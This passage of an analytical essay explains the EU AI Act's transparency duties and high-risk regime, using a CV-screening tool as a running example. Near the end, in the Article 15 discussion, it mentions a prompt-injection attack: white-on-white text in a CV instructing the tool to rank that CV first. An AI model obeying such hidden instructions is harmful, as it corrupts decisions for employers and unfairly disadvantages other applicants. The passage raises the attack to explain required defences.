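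| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system interacts directly with people | Provider | Make sure they know it is AI | This is obvious to a reasonably attentive person |
| A system generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it | The system only assists with standard editing or barely changes the input |
| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | The law permits the use for fighting crime |
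| Someone publishes a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that it is artificial | Art and satire need only a discreet notice |
| Someone publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI wrote it | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

The provider's mark on a generated image lets a platform or newspaper check the file, and may be invisible to viewers. Disclosure tells the audience that a deepfake is artificial. If a politician's opponents publish a fake video without disclosing this, they breach Article 50. If they use the video to deceive voters and the harm is significant, the manipulation ban may also apply.

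Industry and other experts can help write codes of practice on how to mark and label content. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission judges whether following a code is enough to comply, and it can set common rules itself if the code is inadequate. The codes are voluntary, but the legal duties still apply to those who don't follow one. These duties are "light-touch" in the work they involve, but failing to mark synthetic content can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

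Transparency offers limited protection, because users who are told that a chatbot is a machine still don't learn how it is designed to influence them. Cohen suggested extending the duty so that an app designed to change people's habits would have to explain its methods, which Article 50 does not require. For example, an app for cutting down on alcohol might ask whether the user agrees to keep a daily record of drinks and receive up to five messages a day.

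### A spam filter and a chatbot

A spam filter and a customer-service chatbot may use similar language technology. The filter sorts incoming emails but does not converse with anyone or produce content, so Article 50 does not apply to it. If it wrongly hides an important message, the user has no remedy under the AI Act.

The chatbot converses with customers, so the duty of disclosure applies. If it writes its own answers, its provider also has to mark the text as artificial. A company that buys the chatbot and uses it to detect anger in customers' voices has to tell them so. This use also makes the system high-risk, so the high-risk requirements apply in addition to the transparency duty.

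New features can also move the spam filter from having no duties to having light ones. If its provider adds a function that writes and sends replies to unknown senders, the product generates text and interacts with people, so both of the provider's duties apply. A function that only corrects the user's spelling would probably fall under the exception for standard editing.

### Voluntary codes for everything else

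For spam filters and most other AI systems, the Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct (Article 69 in the proposal, now Article 95), which the Commission and the member states must encourage. Companies or their associations can write a code that commits them to some of the high-risk requirements, such as testing or human oversight. Codes can also cover matters the Act does not generally require, including environmental sustainability and accessibility for people with disabilities.

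The case for leaving these systems alone is that regulation should be proportionate to risk. A small firm that sells a spam filter would gain little from a risk management file, and its customers can switch to a competitor if the filter is bad. Other laws still apply, including those on data protection, consumer rights and product safety. Voluntary codes also let companies try safeguards before lawmakers decide whether to impose them.

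The objection is that companies with the most harmful products have the least reason to sign up to voluntary codes. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a user sees next, are the best example. According to internal TikTok research quoted by ICCL, the company's system interferes with sleep, work and school. ICCL asked the Commission to ban recommenders that exploit people's vulnerabilities. A recommender that selects existing videos does not generate content or hold a conversation, and entertainment feeds are not in Annex III, so the AI Act leaves such a system to voluntary codes unless a case meets all the conditions for a ban. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommenders, but smaller services do not have that duty.

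The proportionality argument is convincing for spam filters but much less so for recommenders. A binding duty on every minimal-risk system would still be a poor answer, because it would burden thousands of harmless products to reach a few harmful ones. Adding specific uses to Annex III or Article 50 once there is evidence of harm would fit the risk-based approach better. That depends on the Commission finding such evidence in its yearly reviews and being willing to act on it.

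## High-risk systems: how they are chosen and what they must satisfy

The AI Act lets companies sell high-risk systems only after meeting a long list of requirements. Nearly a hundred pages of Nikolinakos's 2023 book cover how the competing drafts of the Act classified systems as high-risk and what requirements they set for them.

### Two routes into the class

An AI system can be classified as high-risk through product law or Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows both routes as they now stand.

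The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The system must be such a product itself, or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside body to check the product before sale. In a lift, software that holds the doors open when it senses a passenger in the doorway is a safety component, but software that groups passengers by floor to shorten the wait is not.

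The 2026 amendments made that distinction explicit. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance do not count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm memo, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat even a system labelled a "performance optimiser" as high-risk if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard.

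Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. It lists particular uses within each area, so a system is not covered just because it operates in one of them. In education, for example, the annex lists software that marks exams but not software that draws up timetables. In employment, it lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, which includes a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants.

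### The exemption, and who decides

Under the 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. The Council's general approach made an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and the final Act has a more detailed one. An Annex III system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format.
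- It improves the result of finished human work, such as the wording of a recruiter's interview report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, for example that one manager marks applicants unusually harshly, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict performance at work. The CV-ranking tool does this, so it is high-risk whatever its provider believes. Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't gain the exemption by splitting an AI agent into harmless-looking steps, because the assessment covers the combined system.

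The objection to the exemption is that the provider decides whether it applies, and if it decides that it does, it avoids nearly all the duties described below. The Act therefore requires the provider to write down its assessment before sale, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. An authority that doubts the assessment can carry out its own. If it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the requirements, the provider faces a fine.

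In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop registration for exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The amending law still shortened the registration entry by deleting the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The European Union defended the change as more proportionate.

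A journalist can now look up which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. For police, migration and border uses, the entry is not public. The safeguard remains, but it now depends much more on authorities asking for the full assessment. In July 2026, five months after the Act's deadline, those authorities still had only draft classification guidelines.

### The gap Nikolinakos points to

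Nikolinakos begins his treatment of high-risk systems by noting in a heading that the class covers only significant harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and asking, "What About Environmental and Societal Impacts?" He then refers to the principle of beneficence.

Beneficence comes from medical ethics, where it requires doctors to help patients as well as avoid harming them. Applied to AI, it means a system should benefit people and the planet. AI4People, an academic initiative that Nikolinakos discusses earlier in the book, made beneficence one of its five principles. The Expert Group guidelines did not include it in their four principles, which were respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Part of the idea remains in societal and environmental well-being, one of the seven practical requirements the group derived from those principles.

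The other six requirements correspond, loosely in places, to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set the binding requirements for high-risk systems.

| Expert Group requirement | Closest binding counterpart |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Article 9, risk management |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, data governance; separate data protection law covers most of privacy |
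| Transparency | Article 13, information for deployers; Article 12, logs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, which requires checks for bias but not diverse design teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12, documentation and logs; Article 9, risk management |

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act recalls all seven but calls them non-binding. It describes well-being as sustainable AI that benefits everyone, with monitoring of the long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy. Article 9 requires neither. The provider of the CV tool has to look for discrimination, but it does not have to measure the tool's electricity use. It also does not have to consider what happens if most employers in a city buy the tool, and an applicant ranked low at one company is therefore ranked low at the others that use it.

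Other parts of the Act address the environment, but they do not oblige a provider to consider it before selling a high-risk system. Environmental protection is one of the Act's stated aims, and serious environmental harm counts as a "serious incident". An authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers a public interest. The Commission must ask standards bodies for ways to reduce energy use.

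Leaving energy use out of the classification is defensible. The tiers depend on how a system is used, and a CV tool and a spam filter built on the same model may consume similar amounts of electricity. A general duty to report energy use would work better. Beneficence would also be very hard to enforce, because an inspector can identify a harm more easily than decide whether a product does enough good. The societal half of Nikolinakos's question is more troubling, because the effect of one ranking tool on a whole job market does depend on use, and the Act already recognises this kind of societal harm by listing systems that influence elections.

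### Risk management for a CV-screening tool

Once the CV tool is classed as high-risk, its provider must run a risk management system for as long as the tool is in use. The provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how serious they are, takes measures against them, and revises the analysis as evidence comes in from customers.

If the tool marked down applicants with career gaps, it would disadvantage many women who have taken time off to raise children. The provider also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters reading only the top 20 CVs despite instructions to sample the rest.

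Under Article 9, the provider should first remove or reduce the risk through design where technically feasible, perhaps by making the tool ignore career gaps. It should then control any risk it cannot eliminate, and finally inform customers and, where appropriate, train them. Any remaining risk has to be "acceptable".

The provider must also test the tool against measures and thresholds that the provider has fixed beforehand. For example, in a test with 100 qualified men and 100 equally qualified women, the tool might shortlist 40 of the men and 28 of the women, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. The tool passes if the provider had set a minimum of 65%, but fails and needs more work if the minimum was 90%. The Act gives no figure, so the provider makes the first judgement about how much unequal treatment is acceptable, although discrimination law may later override that judgement.

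The 2021 proposal required providers to consider all "known and foreseeable" risks. The final text narrows this somewhat, to risks that are known or *reasonably* foreseeable and that providers can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. This is sensible for a firm that cannot control its customers' hiring policies, but it also makes it easier for the firm to treat a foreseeable problem as the customer's responsibility.

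### Data governance

The 2021 proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Read literally, this requirement would rule out any collection of half a million CVs, because people mistype dates, exaggerate their experience and leave things out. The Council softened the requirement in its general approach. Under the final Article 10, data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

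The change was necessary, and it probably does applicants little harm, because error-free data can still produce an unfair tool. A tool trained on ten years of accurate hiring records learns whom managers used to hire, not who did the job well. Article 10 addresses this problem more directly than a ban on errors could, by requiring the provider to state what it assumes the data measure, examine them for bias, and take steps to prevent or reduce the bias it finds.

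The data must also suit the place where customers will use the tool. A model trained on German CVs may misread Greek qualifications. The Act presumes that a provider meets this requirement if it trained and tested the tool on data from the intended setting. A tool that keeps learning after sale may learn only from the people it has shortlisted and so reinforce its early mistakes. Article 15 requires the provider to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

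To check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally bars it from processing. The Act makes an exception for correcting bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider has to restrict access to the data, share them with nobody and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 law extended the exception to deployers, so an employer can now run its own check under the same conditions, but is not required to.

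### Records, instructions and human oversight

Before sale, the provider prepares technical documentation that explains the tool's logic, what it optimises for, where its data came from and how it performed in tests. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider keeps this documentation for ten years. The tool must record events automatically, and the provider and employer keep the logs they control for at least six months.

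The employer receives instructions covering the tool's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. When appropriate, they also cover its performance for particular groups. An employer could learn, for example, that the tool is less reliable for applicants who trained abroad.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. A recruiter, for example, must be able to interpret a system's ranking, disregard it and stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The 2021 proposal called for overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limits, a standard that even the engineers who build a large neural network could hardly meet. The final text calls for them to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limits.

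A more useful change is that Article 26 requires deployers, here the employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2021 articles had no such staffing rule. But the Act does not specify how much time a reviewer needs. A recruiter who has two hours for 800 ranked CVs can give each one nine seconds, and will in practice accept most of the ranking. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

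Even with enough time, a recruiter may miss bias, because it usually shows up only across hundreds of decisions and the recruiter sees applicants one at a time. Someone who carefully reads a rejected woman's CV may find nothing odd. Human oversight can catch a gross error, such as a tool that misidentifies an applicant's profession, but testing and data checks protect better against discrimination.

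Finally, the tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and withstand faults and attacks. Article 15 requires defences, where appropriate, against tampering with the training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as an instruction hidden in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the tool to rank that CV first.

### Who checks the provider

Next, the provider of the CV tool carries out the conformity assessment alone. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the tool. If it later makes a substantial unplanned change, it has to repeat the assessment.

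| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as CV screening | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute rules | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without such standards or rules, or that follows them only in part | An outside body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the product law designates, with the AI requirements added to the same check |

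An outside body can examine the training data and run its own tests. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. Its certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years, though it can renew them.

Harmonised standards turn general words such as "appropriate" into technical steps. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the Act presumes that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution meets the requirements. If standards arrive late or neglect fundamental rights, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" instead. The standards have been delayed, and without them or common specifications, an outside body must assess a biometric system, while the CV tool's provider still assesses its own system, with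 less guidance.

Critics of this arrangement can fairly say that the company with the most to gain from a pass decides whether its own system passes. The case for it rests on long experience with product safety, where manufacturers of many ordinary goods assess themselves because they know the product best and an outside check of every model would be slow and expensive. The signed declaration makes the provider responsible, and authorities can later demand the file, order corrections or take the system off the market. There are also too few qualified outside bodies, and their late arrival was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

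High-risk AI systems differ from ordinary goods in how people discover a fault. The owner of a toaster knows when it catches fire, but an applicant whom a CV tool ranks 300th sees only a rejection, and the employer never learns what the better candidate would have achieved. Self-assessment therefore seems reasonable for documentation and cybersecurity, but much less so for discrimination. Recruitment would be a good place to start extending outside assessment to other Annex III uses, which the Commission can do by delegated act after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough outside bodies exist.

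Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but an ordinary private employer that buys the CV tool does not have to.

### Duties along the supply chain

Several companies may stand between a hiring tool's provider and the job applicant. Nikolinakos argues in a heading that duties must be divided to reflect this complexity. Under the Act, an importer must verify that the provider has done the conformity assessment, and a distributor must check for the CE mark and the instructions. The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, report serious incidents and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

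A company becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not previously high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could become the provider of a high-risk system even if it wrote none of the software.

Such an employer would need help from the chatbot's original provider. The 2021 proposal did not require the provider to help, but the final Act does. The 2026 amendments specify this help in more detail, listing documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing, and they add fines for refusing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. But a standard clause in the terms of service may not prevent its system from being classified as high-risk.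 Under the draft guidelines, a provider whose marketing or technical examples make high-risk uses foreseeable has to exclude those uses consistently across all its materials.

### Can affected people complain?

Nikolinakos raised this question when the proposal gave affected people no right to complain to the authorities. Article 85 of the final Act lets anyone, including organisations such as trade unions, complain to the national market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act.

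Under Article 85, the authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but a rejected applicant gets no right to compensation or a new decision. To seek either, the applicant needs discrimination law and some evidence. The employer's duty to disclose the tool helps a little, as does a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the provider's documentation through the authority. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether the tool discriminates, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test.
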